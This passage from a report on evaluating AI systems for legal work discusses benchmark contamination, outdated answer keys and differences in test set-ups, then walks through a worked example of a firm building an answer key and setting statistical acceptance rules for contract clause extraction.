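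Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for contamination in SARA, a public tax-law test from 2020. They first showed models several versions of a SARA question, all with the same meaning, and asked which had the original wording. A model that had never seen the test should do no better than chance. They estimated contamination for each model after adjusting for chance and for models' tendency to favour certain positions in a list. They then changed the numbers in both the tax rules and the cases, so that a remembered answer would be wrong.

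| Model | Estimated contamination | Yes-or-no questions, original | Yes-or-no questions, new numbers | Exact tax, original | Exact tax, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25–29% | 80% | 80% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31–37% | 80% | 84% | 42% | 32% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47–57% | 97% | 73% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67–73% | 96% | 70% | 73% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–92% | 99% | 75% | 81% | 73% |

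The newer models' large drops on yes-or-no questions are consistent with partial memorization of the test. But GPT-5.1 fell as far as Gemini 3 Pro with about half the estimated contamination, so memorization probably isn't the whole explanation. The false statements in the new questions differed from the correct tax by only 1% to 5%, which may have made them harder to spot than those in the original questions. GPT-4o's score held steady at 80%, but it calculated the exact tax correctly only 10% of the time, so the steady score isn't evidence of sound reasoning. The study is good evidence that scores on an old public test overstate how well models handle new cases, but it can't establish by how much.

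Demir found a smaller effect on CaseHOLD. Given only a case's citation, without the surrounding passage, the strongest models picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing, so they had evidently learned much of the case law. Yet removing the names and citations from the full passages lowered models' scores by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so most of their success didn't depend on recognizing the case. Demir's tests can't rule out that the models saw the passages themselves in training.

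How much contamination matters depends on the job. A lawyer doing research wants a system that knows what published cases held, but remembering an old public contract doesn't help with one a client signed last week. The best evidence on new contracts is reassuring. Of the 119 contracts in Arbel and Hoffman's larger experiment on hidden terms, 112 became public after August 2025, when the training data of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended. Every model recovered between 84% and 92% of the terms, and models with later cutoffs did no better. However, lawyers copy from old contracts, so much of the wording in a new one may be familiar to the models.

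Outside law, contamination seems to be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some base models, which haven't gone through the later stages of training, can write out complete test questions and their reference answers when neither is in the prompt.

A legal test can also contain its own answers, even if the model never saw the test in training. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines tests built from courts' published records, in which the text shown to the model may include the label it has to supply. High accuracy then measures the ability to find that label in the text. *Multi-Legal-Bench* recommends publishing the score of a simple text search, which uses no model, next to the models' scores. If the search does nearly as well, the test doesn't measure legal understanding.

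Private tests avoid most of these problems. Chen and colleagues report that Thomson Reuters' legal experts have written more than 11,000 test items that the company keeps to itself, and argue that such items can't appear in anyone else's training data. But outsiders can't inspect the items, so they have to trust the company's selection. A private test run by someone who doesn't sell the products, such as Vals AI, is usually the better compromise.

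### Whether the answers are still good law

LawBench, a Chinese test from 2023, includes 462 questions that ask a model to recite the text of a given law. Huang, Hu and colleagues checked these questions by hand in *PoliLegalLM* (2026) and found that some reference answers had always been wrong and others had become wrong when the legislature changed the law. On the outdated questions, a model that recited the current text would lose marks.

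The repaired version of LawBench leaves out the questions with obvious errors and adds "as of September 2023" to the rest. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but the questions now measure how well a model remembers the law of September 2023, which isn't what a lawyer advising a client today needs. Scores on the repaired version are not comparable with LawBench scores from other sources.

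*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) examined 53 legal benchmarks from 19 jurisdictions. Statutes appear in the answers of 44 of them, but only nine record which version of a statute the answer relies on, and none grades a model on using the right version. The paper also checked a Thai answer key that the same team had built in 2024 and found that 2.3% of its citations were out of date two years later. That share is small, but it will grow as the law changes.

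One of their cases shows how an outdated or premature version of a statute can reverse an answer. A Thai woman with no spouse, children or surviving parents died, and her sister claimed a pension payment. In 2014 the Supreme Court refused the claim because the law did not list siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model reached the court's answer when given the older text, but answered that the sister should be paid when given the current text. Both answers cite the same section, so a grader that checks only section numbers would not distinguish them.

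Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 open models the current text of amended laws instead of the text that applied at the time. The models' scores fell modestly, by an average of 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They fell by 0.45 where the amendment had changed the rule and did not fall where it had changed only the wording.

Legal answers copied from websites go out of date quickly. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) examined 78,361 published answers to legal questions and found that 36% cited at least one law no longer in force. Even among answers from 2026, 16% did. Most of these outdated answers cited the right law when they were written, but a test built from the full set would include them.

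A test's age is a serious concern for scores on legal research and on judging contract clauses, but a minor one for scores on finding clauses. CUAD's answers about whether a signed contract contains a liability cap remain valid however old they are, but whether a court would enforce the cap can change.

### Whether the test still separates systems

A test doesn't help in choosing a system when all the serious candidates score about the same. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten large models, LegalBench scores ranged from 76.8% to 84.3%, while scores on Harvey's agent benchmark ranged from 55.5% to 86.9%. The table shows some of those models and two smaller ones, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5. The Harvey column must be the share of criteria met, since no model has completed close to 87% of the tasks.

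| Model | LegalBench | ContractScrub | Harvey's agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 59.6% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.1% | 54.8% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 65.4% | 76.1% |
| Thomson 1.0 Large | 82.3% | 56.3% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 61.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.4% | 51.1% | 80.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.7% | 36.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 78.8% | 40.9% | 70.6% |

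Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among the ten large models on LegalBench but last on Harvey's benchmark. Gemma 4 31B, a small open model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 on LegalBench but met about a third as many of the criteria in Harvey's benchmark. A buyer who used LegalBench scores to choose a system for due diligence memos could easily pick the worst one for that work.

The tasks explain much of the difference. LegalBench turns CUAD into yes-or-no questions about a single passage, such as whether it grants a licence to the licensee's affiliates. Finding that passage in a long contract is much harder, and writing a memo about twenty contracts is harder still. Because the scores are bunched together, a firm whose work consists of short classification questions can probably choose among these models by price, or by whether it can run the model on its own computers.

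ContractScrub, the proofreading test, is between the other two in difficulty and separates the models well. Models have also made some progress on it. Only one found more than 60% of the errors in the original study, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 have both since done so.

Thomson Reuters built one of the models in the table and ran all of them in its own set-up, which is reason for some caution about their ranking on Harvey's benchmark. A model may have scored low there because it doesn't suit the software around it.

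### Whether the tested system is the one on offer

Vals AI warns that its results on Harvey's private tasks are not comparable with results from its own earlier version or from Artificial Analysis. The tasks are nearly identical, but the software that runs the models differs. Vals AI uses Harvey's tools for producing documents, with some changes. For example, its software now shortens the record of a session that has grown too long for the model, where the run would previously have failed, and prompts a model that stops without declaring its work finished. In its July 2026 test, Artificial Analysis left out Harvey's document tools, wrote its own instructions and gave no credit for a deliverable with the wrong filename.

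Claude Fable 5 completed 14.2% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's July test, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5.0% in Vals AI's November test. A buyer comparing these figures could easily conclude that the newer model is much worse at legal work, but the comparison doesn't support that because the tests used different tools, judges and grading rules. The July figure also includes one task that Claude Opus 4.8 did as a fallback.

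A small version change can make a large difference to a score. On Vals AI's November board, GPT-6 Astra completed 7.1% of the tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 16.3%, so a product page that says only "powered by Astra" doesn't give enough detail to tell which score applies. The effort setting also matters, but settings are hard to compare between companies because Vals AI uses each provider's own labels, and "medium" for one model may involve far more work than "medium" for another.

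Vendors also change their products between the test and the sale. LLRX points out that the 2024 tests of legal research tools covered older versions, and Lexis+ AI's answers were changing even during the testing. A buyer should ask a vendor for the model version, effort setting, tools and date behind any score it quotes, and whether customers get the same configuration. If the vendor can't answer, the buyer can't assume the score applies to the product on sale.

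### How common the clause is

As an earlier example showed, precision falls when a clause is rare, even if the system's error rates stay the same. We can estimate how far it falls from Yadav and Gurugubelli's test, in which GPT-5.2 had a miss rate of 11.6% and a false alarm rate of 11.8%. Suppose a firm uses a system with those rates to look for a clause in 1,000 contracts, half of which contain it.

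The system finds 500 × 0.884 = 442 of the clauses and misses 58. It also reports the clause in 500 × 0.118 = 59 contracts that don't have it. Precision is 442 / (442 + 59), or 88%.

Now suppose that only 5% of the contracts contain the clause. The system finds 50 × 0.884, or about 44, and misses about 6. But there are now 950 contracts without the clause, and it raises a false alarm on 950 × 0.118, or about 112 of them. Precision is 44 / (44 + 112), or 28%. In general, if p is the share of contracts with the clause, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate,

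precision = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f]

| Contracts with the clause | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | "No clause" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 of 1,000 | 707 | 93 | 24 | 97% | 34% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 442 | 58 | 59 | 88% | 12% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 44 | 6 | 112 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 9 | 1 | 117 | 7% | 0.1% |

A system with 28% precision may still be worth using. A lawyer who opens only the flagged contracts reads 156 instead of 1,000 and misses about six clauses. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed clause would do. The last column shows the opposite problem with common clauses. If 80% of the contracts have a governing law clause, about a third of the contracts that the system reports as lacking one actually have it, so a lawyer should recheck those contracts first.

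The calculation assumes the same error rates for every clause, which is unlikely to be true. The rates are averages over 41 clause types, and models tend to do worse on rare ones, so a firm looking for a rare clause should expect more misses than the table shows.

Some tests use contracts that contain unusually many of the terms they look for. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compares general models with small models trained to extract contract terms. Its data come from public filings of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens in which a first automated pass had found at least 22 of the 26 terms (85%). On such contracts, a system with the error rates above would have precision of about 98%. Choosing such contracts makes sense for training a model because it supplies many examples of each term, but a buyer can't expect the same precision in a mixed folder of short purchase orders and old letters.

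### Whether the answers stay the same

Lawyers don't word their questions the way test authors do, so a score is more useful if the system gives the same answer when a question is reworded. The evidence on this is mixed. Kordjamshidi and colleagues had a model paraphrase 172 of the SARA cases without changing their meaning or any of the numbers. Across 12 models, accuracy changes ranged from a three-point loss to a six-point gain and averaged close to zero.

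*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found a much larger effect on the law questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points when the questions referred to things indirectly. The paper attributes the fall to the models' familiarity with the original phrasing. Indirect questions may also be harder, because the model first has to work out what they refer to. Clients often ask questions in this indirect way, so the fall matters whatever its cause.

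Average accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86% to 92% on the paraphrased tax cases, so it must have changed its answer on at least about ten of the 172. It may have changed many more, since changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the average. Commercial products can be much less stable, as the fifty-state tool from Lexis showed.

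No large published study seems to put the same legal questions to the same system many times. Several testers run each model three times, but they usually publish only the average, which does not show whether the model repeats the same errors. Suppose two systems both score 90%, but one always gets the same 10% of contracts wrong, while the other has a random one-in-ten chance of getting each contract wrong. Asking the second system three times and taking the majority answer would cut its error rate to about 3%, and any disagreement would show which contracts to check. Repeating the question would not help with the first system, because it would give the same wrong answers each time.

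## Testing a system on a firm's own documents

The American Bar Association's July 2024 ethics opinion on generative AI suggests that a lawyer who wants a system to summarise many long contracts may not need to read them all if the lawyer first tests it on a smaller subset and finds the summaries accurate. The National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the example leaves out whether the subset is representative, how serious a missed provision would be, and whether the vendor has changed the system since the test.

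State guidance is similarly general. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) requires lawyers to understand a system's capabilities and limitations before using it. The State Bar of Arizona's *GenAI Tool Evaluation Checklist for Legal Practice* tells lawyers to define the use, weigh the consequences of errors and ask the vendor for error rates. Neither specifies how many documents to test or how many errors are too many.

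Many firms run a pilot instead. Gowling WLG's *A Practical Playbook for Generative AI in Legal Practice* describes a 2025 pilot in which more than 300 lawyers and other staff in Canada tried seven tools over 12 weeks. A pilot is a good way to learn where a tool fits into the work, but a firm can calculate a miss rate from it only if someone has worked out the right answers independently.

In this invented example of a proper test, a law firm is advising a client that is buying a manufacturer with 2,400 supplier contracts. The firm wants a system to extract six terms from each contract.

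### 1. State the job and rank the errors

The firm first turns each term into a closed question with a definition. For change of control, it might ask, "If the manufacturer gets a new owner, can the supplier end the contract or withhold a required consent?" This works better than "Find change-of-control clauses" because some contracts have no clause with that name but treat a merger as an assignment that needs consent. Harvey built a contract test from questions of this kind. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) reports that the test used between 22 questions per contract for side letters (agreements with individual investors) and 37 for limited partnership agreements.

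Next the firm ranks the terms by the harm a miss would do.

| Term | What could happen if the system misses it | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Change of control | A key supplier leaves after closing | High |
| Exclusivity | The client can't move purchases to its own suppliers | High |
| Minimum purchase | The client must pay for goods it doesn't need | High |
| Cap on the supplier's liability | The client overestimates what it can recover | Medium |
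| Notice needed to stop renewal | The client is tied to a contract for another year | Medium |
| Governing law | A lawyer looks it up later | Low |

For each term, the firm also needs to rank errors of content by seriousness before it sees the system's answers. Otherwise it will be tempted to call the system's errors minor. Reporting that a supplier must be notified of a sale, when the supplier must consent to it, is a serious error, while giving the wrong section number for a clause quoted in full is a minor one.

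### 2. Draw the sample and fix it

Of the 2,400 contracts, 1,800 use the manufacturer's standard purchase terms, and the firm expects few surprises in them. The other 600 were negotiated or use the supplier's own form. The firm draws 100 contracts at random from the first group and 200 from the second. About 5% of the first group and 30% of the second contain a change-of-control clause, so the sample has 5 + 60 = 65 contracts with one. A random sample of all 2,400 would have needed about 530 contracts to include 60.

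Negotiated contracts also matter because models have more trouble with unusual terms, as Arbel and Hoffman found in their test with hidden clauses. The sample should include scans, contracts with amendments in separate files, and contracts that predate the current template, if the full set has them. It should include few contracts copied from the same supplier's form, since sixty copies of one clause are closer to one test case than to sixty.

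The firm then fixes the list of test contracts, and nobody may drop one later for being "unrepresentative". It also sets aside 30 other contracts for practice, where it can adjust its instructions to the system as often as it likes. Tuning on the test contracts would make the result look better than it is. Tekin set an older model's cut-offs on 62 separate contracts, aiming to find 90% of the marked passages, but the model found 82% in the test contracts. Part of the shortfall came from 12 clause types for which the model couldn't reach the target even on the 62 contracts.

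Before uploading anything, the firm has to check what the vendor does with the documents. Arizona's checklist applies this to trials and pilots as well as regular use.

### 3. Build the answer key

Two lawyers read all 300 contracts and answer the six questions without seeing each other's answers or the system's. They also mark the passage each answer relies on, because people can agree on a conclusion for different reasons. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), a study of applications by electricity customers, the checkers reached the same decision in 80% of the cases they both checked but named the same set of deciding clauses in only 15%. They weren't lawyers, and there were only 20 shared cases.

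For change of control, the two lawyers' answers look like this.

| | B finds a clause | B finds none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finds a clause | 54 | 10 | 64 |
| A finds none | 8 | 228 | 236 |
| Total | 62 | 238 | 300 |

They agree on 282 of 300 contracts, or 94%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most contracts have no such clause and both lawyers usually answer no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance,

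κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Lawyer A finds a clause in 64 of 300 contracts and lawyer B in 62, so the chance that both would do so at random is 64/300 × 62/300, or 0.044. The chance that both would find none is 236/300 × 238/300, or 0.624. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.668, and

κ = (0.94 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) ≈ 0.82

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On the usual scale, which *LAMUS* (2026) reproduces, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Harder legal questions give much lower values. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026), two legally trained readers judged whether passages in French court decisions applied an article of law without citing it. They agreed on 66.6% of the passages, a kappa of 0.33. If a firm's lawyers agree that little, the question probably needs a better definition, and no system can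 be expected to score well against the answer key.

Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the answers are the same. On exclusivity, both lawyers find a clause in 3 contracts, each finds one in 3 others where the other lawyer doesn't, and neither finds one in the remaining 291. They agree on 98% of contracts, but they would agree on 96% by chance, so kappa is 0.49. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts rated summaries of Italian court decisions. They gave identical ratings for form 79% of the time, but kappa was −0.11 because almost every rating was a 4 or a 5. With a rare clause, it is more useful to count the contracts that both lawyers marked and those that only one did. Here those counts are 3 and 6, so the lawyers disagree on 6 of the 9 contracts where at least one of them found a clause.

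A third, more senior lawyer decides the disputes. Of the 18 contracts disputed on change of control, 10 do contain a clause. The third lawyer also rereads one in five of the 228 contracts in which neither of the first two lawyers found one, and finds a clause that both missed because it sits under the heading "Assignment". The firm then has someone reread the rest of the 228, and that person finds no more. The final key has 54 + 10 + 1 = 65 clauses.

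This work also gives a baseline for lawyers' accuracy with no extra effort. Working alone, lawyer A found 60 of the 65 clauses and lawyer B found 58, so they missed 8% and 11%.

Harvey's method is cheaper. Contracted transactional lawyers and Harvey's product answered the same questions, and in-house legal researchers settled the differences. The researchers also checked a sample of the matching answers, in case the lawyers and the product had made the same mistake. Harvey uses the resulting answer key to score later versions of the product, and it keeps correcting the key by sampling both agreements and disagreements. By late 2025 the test had more than 4,000 data points.

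A buyer shouldn't copy the first step, because the system under test helps to decide which answers anyone reviews. If a lawyer and the product both overlook a clause, only the spot check can reveal it. The method suits Harvey's aim of tracking its product over time, though the people who settle the disputes also work for the vendor. Using two independent lawyers costs more but keeps the system from influencing the answer key. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) reports that many legal language studies use only one annotator or don't report agreement.

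The answer key may still have gaps, as the US Department of Labor's survey of unemployment law did. When the system reports a clause that the key lacks, a lawyer should recheck the document without knowing which of the two listed the clause. The lawyer should recheck some of the answers where the system and the key agree in the same way, because rechecking only the system's apparent errors can raise its score but never lower it.

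### 4. Run the system that lawyers will use

The test should use the model version, effort setting, instructions and file formats that the lawyers will use on the deal. The layout of the questions can also matter. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on confidentiality agreements. For each of 30 contracts, each model judged one chosen statement 12 times. The model saw the statement alone or beside 16 others, and sometimes had to judge all 17, with the chosen one either first or last. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge it last instead of first, 14 of 90 answers changed, 12 of them from right to wrong. If lawyers will ask all six questions at once, the test should also ask them together.

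| Model | Right all 12 times | Same wrong answer all 12 times | Answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 30 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22 of 30 | 6 | 2 |

GPT-6 Astra was the more consistent of the two, but it repeated most of its errors every time. In a follow-up on 93 more contracts, Sonnet gave the same answer 12 times for 76 of them, and 70 of those answers were right. Zhang and colleagues found that taking a majority vote brought only small and uncertain gains.

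On harder extraction tasks, two runs of the same system can differ more than two people do. Piccioli and colleagues ran the same pipeline twice on 50 tax judgments with identical settings. The F1 between the two runs was 78% for legal issues and 73% for citations, while the F1 between the two experts was 88% and 97%. The pipeline used DeepSeek V3, an older model, and the runs were compared before a filter removed invented citations.

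A model can cite different passages for the same answer when a prompt is repeated. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) ran 70 prompts five times on each of several hosted models. Depending on the model, between 0 and 30 prompts got the same answer every time but with different cited passages. Two lawyers who run the same prompt may therefore get the same answer but different passages to check it against.

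The firm in the example runs the system on all 300 contracts three times, on different days, and records the version and date of each run. It decides in advance to score the first run and uses the other two to see which answers change, because picking the best run afterwards would inflate the score. Three runs don't triple the sample size, since each run covers the same 65 change-of-control clauses.

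### 5. Count misses and false alarms for each term

Suppose the system misses none of the clauses of one type. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

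The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testing a system on 60 contracts that contain the clause and finding no errors therefore supports an error rate below 5%, and 300 such contracts with no errors support a rate below 1%.

Misses raise the limit. The 3 in 3/n becomes a larger number, and the test needs more cases to support the same statement.

| Misses | Divide this by n for the upper 95% limit | Cases needed to support "below 5%" |
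|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 60 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 95 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 126 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 155 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 183 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 210 |

These limits are one-sided because the firm only needs to know how high the rate could be. They are slightly too high for small samples.

The firm's results are below. "Seriously wrong" means the system found the clause but made a content error that the firm had ranked as serious. A lawyer, instead of a model, compared each answer with the key because model judges have faults of their own.

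| Term | Contracts with it | Missed | Upper limit on miss rate | Found but seriously wrong | Contracts without it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of control | 65 | 0 | 4.6% | 4 | 235 | 26 |
| Exclusivity | 7 | 0 | 35% | 1 | 293 | 9 |
| Minimum purchase | 62 | 3 | 12.5% | 6 | 238 | 14 |
| Liability cap | 180 | 4 | 5.1% | 11 | 120 | 8 |
| Renewal notice | 150 | 5 | 7.0% | 7 | 150 | 6 |
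| Governing law | 282 | 2 | 2.2% | 1 | 18 | 1 |

A single accuracy figure would have hidden most of what the test found. The system missed 3 of 62 minimum purchase commitments (4.8%), compared with 2.2% of liability caps, but with so few examples, the true rate for minimum purchases could be as high as one in eight. When the firm checked the three contracts, it found that in two of them, all three runs had missed the commitment because it was in a pricing schedule at the end. There may be more such misses in the other 2,100 contracts.

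Seven exclusivity clauses are too few to judge the system on. It found all seven, but a system that misses a third of such clauses would still do that about 6% of the time. The 35% comes from the full formula because 3/n is too rough with so few cases. Published tests have the same problem. Tekin found that only nine of the 41 clause types in CUAD's standard test set of 102 contracts had at least 30 contracts with the clause and 30 without. Even 30 is few, since a system that finds 27 of 30 clauses could have a true rate anywhere from 74% to 96%.

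The same arithmetic applies to the spot check of the answer key. If the third lawyer had found no missed clauses in those 46 contracts, up to 6.5% of the 228, or about 15 contracts, could still have contained a clause that both lawyers had missed. A spot check that finds no errors is therefore fairly weak evidence that a key is complete.

The false alarms also need to be scaled up separately for each contract type, because negotiated contracts are a larger share of the sample than of the full set. The system raised 26 false alarms on change of control, 6 in 95 standard contracts and 20 in 140 negotiated ones. At those rates, it would raise about 168 false alarms across all 2,400 contracts, 108 in standard contracts and 60 in negotiated ones. It would also flag about 270 real clauses, so the lawyers would open about 440 flagged contracts and find a clause in 62% of them, compared with 71%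 in the sample.

### Rare terms and planted errors

The firm could get more cases of a rare term by inserting it into contracts that lack it. Adding exclusivity clauses to 53 contracts, for example, would bring the total to 60. The firm could also reverse one term in a copy of a contract and check that the system's answer changes. Arbel and Hoffman did something similar when they rewrote contracts so that the terms surrounding a hidden clause suggested the opposite, and the models' predictions about the clause changed with the text.

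Planted clauses are easier to find than real ones if they have tidy wording and an obvious heading. They also test only for problems that someone thought of. The Japanese study *XLaw-JP-27B* gives some evidence of how much these limits matter. Its author planted 26 kinds of one-sided problem, such as unlimited liability for one party or payment terms longer than 60 days, in 322 sound clauses from government model contracts, then trained a 27-billion-parameter open model on reviews of the altered clauses.

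The untrained model covered 24.0% of the points on the study's clause-review checklists, and the model trained on planted problems covered 24.2%. The paper suggests that the checklists emphasise consequences for start-ups, such as the effect of a clause on a later sale or stock market listing, which the planted problems didn't cover. That may be part of the reason, but the score was still 24.0% after a second round added start-up and intellectual property problems, bringing the total to 34 kinds of problem.

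This evidence is indirect because the planted problems were training material, and the paper doesn't use them to test the finished model. It still suggests that spotting a planted flaw and understanding what a clause means for a particular client are different skills. A firm learns much more when a system misses planted clauses than when it finds them all, and should record a perfect result separately from the results on real contracts. Real exclusivity clauses from the firm's earlier deals would be better test cases, if client confidentiality allows their use.

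### 6. Set the acceptance rule before seeing the results

Before the first run, the firm should write down what result would be good enough. Otherwise, if the system misses three purchase commitments, someone may excuse the errors by deciding that those contracts were unusual.

The main question is whether lawyers may leave a contract unread when the system reports that it lacks a term. Suppose that checking one contract for one term costs $50. Reading it is worthwhile if the chance that the system is wrong, multiplied by the cost of a miss, is more than $50. So the highest share of wrong "no" answers that the firm should tolerate is

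$50 / cost of a miss

Take renewal notices. The system answered "no" on 149 contracts and was wrong on 5, or 3.4%. At the upper limit for its miss rate, it would have been wrong on about 6.8%. (These figures ignore the scaling for standard contracts, to keep the arithmetic short.)

| Cost of one miss | Highest tolerable share of wrong "no" answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 10% | Rely on the system |
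| $1,000 | 5% | Depends on whether the rule uses the measured rate or the upper limit |
| $2,000 | 2.5% | Read the contracts |

In the middle row, the measured rate passes and the upper limit fails, so a firm that chose between them after seeing the results could justify either accepting or rejecting the system. The firm therefore has to choose its rule before the test. The upper limit is the safer choice for anything a client would complain about.

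The result is very different for change-of-control clauses. If a miss costs $100,000, the tolerable share of wrong "no" answers is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000. The system would answer "no" on about 360 of the 600 negotiated contracts. To meet the rule there, it would need a miss rate of about 0.1%. Showing that would take some 3,000 such clauses tested without a miss, but the whole group has only about 180, so no test on these contracts could be large enough. Reading all 360 contracts costs $18,000, much less than one miss, so the lawyers should read them whatever the test shows.

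The system found all 65 clauses in the test, including those that one or both lawyers had missed, so it is well worth running as a second reader on these contracts. The test has only five cases for the 1,800 standard contracts, far too few to judge how reliable the system is on them. The firm could use ordinary comparison software to find every contract that departs from the template and treat those as negotiated contracts.

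A rule can also be too strict. Requiring no misses in 60 cases would reject a good system nearly half the time. Allowing up to three misses in 155 cases gives the same protection against a bad system and rejects a good one much less often.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing "no misses in 60" | Chance of passing "at most 3 in 155" |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 93% |
| 2% | 30% | 62% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

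The fairer rule needs more than twice as many cases. If each contract takes half an hour, two lawyers reading 300 contracts spend 300 hours, a quarter of the 1,200 hours one lawyer would need to read all 2,400. The 300 contracts belong to the deal, so someone would have had to review many of them anyway. But for a single small deal, a firm may do better to skip the full test, have lawyers read everything and use the system only as a second reader. The full test makes more sense for a firm that does this kind of work every month and can reuse the answer key.

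### 7. Repeat the test when the system changes

A test result applies to the version tested, and firms don't control when that version changes. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business software built on language models, warns that providers retire a model within 12 to 18 months of its general release and don't always publish a list of changes when they update one. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of an unannounced change, but the trial was small and manual, and ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result.

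California's bar guidance requires lawyers to reassess a system periodically, because updates change it, and whenever they use it for a new legal task. The D.C. Bar says that firms cannot treat choosing a tool as a one-time decision. Firms can ask vendors for more notice of updates. Litig, a group of legal technology professionals, published a standard form in October 2025 on which suppliers disclose how they develop, test and maintain their products.

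The firm keeps the 300 contracts and their key as a fixed test. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning such a test whenever the model version, the instructions, the search method or the document collection changes. *RADE* (2026) adds a second, fresh set of documents and measures the share of items whose outcome differs between the old and new versions. A change may be an improvement, so this share is mainly useful for finding answers to review. It also misses cases where the system still reports a liability cap but now gives the wrong amount, so the firm has to compare the content of the answers too.

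Suppose the vendor switches models, and the new version misses 2 of the 65 change-of-control clauses, where the old one missed none. The difference could easily be chance, so the test doesn't prove that the new version is worse. But the upper limit on its miss rate is now 6.3/65, or 9.7%, so the firm can no longer say that the rate is below 5%. If the firm's rule requires that, the new version fails until more cases support the claim.

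Each time the firm rewrites its instructions to correct an error on the fixed set of 300 contracts, that set becomes more like the practice set, and a better score on it means less. The firm can replace some of the old contracts with ones from each new deal, as long as two lawyers answer the questions about them before anyone runs the system.

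## Checking the system's work once it is in use

A firm that has tested a system knows roughly how often it makes mistakes, but not which of its future answers will be wrong. Reviewers have to find those, and they miss some. The number of errors that reach a client depends on the reviewers as much as on the system, but researchers have measured how often systems make errors far more than how well reviewers catch them.

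### Which errors a reviewer can see

Finding an error in AI-written legal work can take anywhere from a few seconds to as long as the original job. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, pairs the mistakes in AI-written briefs with the checks that find them. Anyone can find an invented case by looking up its citation in CourtListener, a free database from the Free Law Project, which published Hicks's article. A citator, which records how later courts have treated a case, shows whether it is still good law. Checking whether a brief describes a case correctly requires reading the case. Noticing that a brief has conceded a point the client could have won takes a lawyer who knows the client, because no database will show it.

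When a system leaves something out, its output doesn't show what is missing. In *From Process to Evidence* (2026), Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, concludes that reviewing the output cannot, even in principle, meet a lawyer's duty when it comes to omissions, because finding one means doing the work again.

An experienced lawyer may well notice that a memo ignores the leading case, or that a summary of a supply contract lists no liability cap. But lawyers are less likely to notice that a summary has left out a term they had no reason to expect, and those terms are often the ones that matter most in a deal.

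Missed clauses can be easier to catch if a system has to answer yes or no for each of, say, 40 contract terms, because a missed clause then appears as a "no" that someone can check. The reviewer still has to open the contract, but knows what to look for. A free-form summary that misses a clause has no entry for it to prompt that check.

### Errors left after review

A simple formula combines the system's mistakes with the reviewer's:

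errors left = answers × error rate × (1 − share the reviewer catches)

Suppose a system answers four questions about each of 1,000 contracts, and 5% of its 4,000 answers are wrong. A reviewer who checks every answer and catches 80% of the errors leaves

4,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.80) = 40

A better system reduces this number only if the reviewer stays alert. If the error rate is 2% but the reviewer has come to trust the system and catches only half its errors, the result is again 40.

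Many reviewers check only the clauses that the system reports, so they don't find the ones it missed. Suppose the system gives 4,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. It reports a clause in 1,000 answers and "no clause" in the other 3,000. In 120 of the 200 errors, the system reported a clause that is absent or got its content wrong. In the other 80, it missed a clause.

| What the reviewer checks | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors left |
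|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer, catching 80% of errors | 4,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Reported clauses only, catching 95% | 1,000 | 114 | 86 |
| Reported clauses only, catching all | 1,000 | 120 | 80 |

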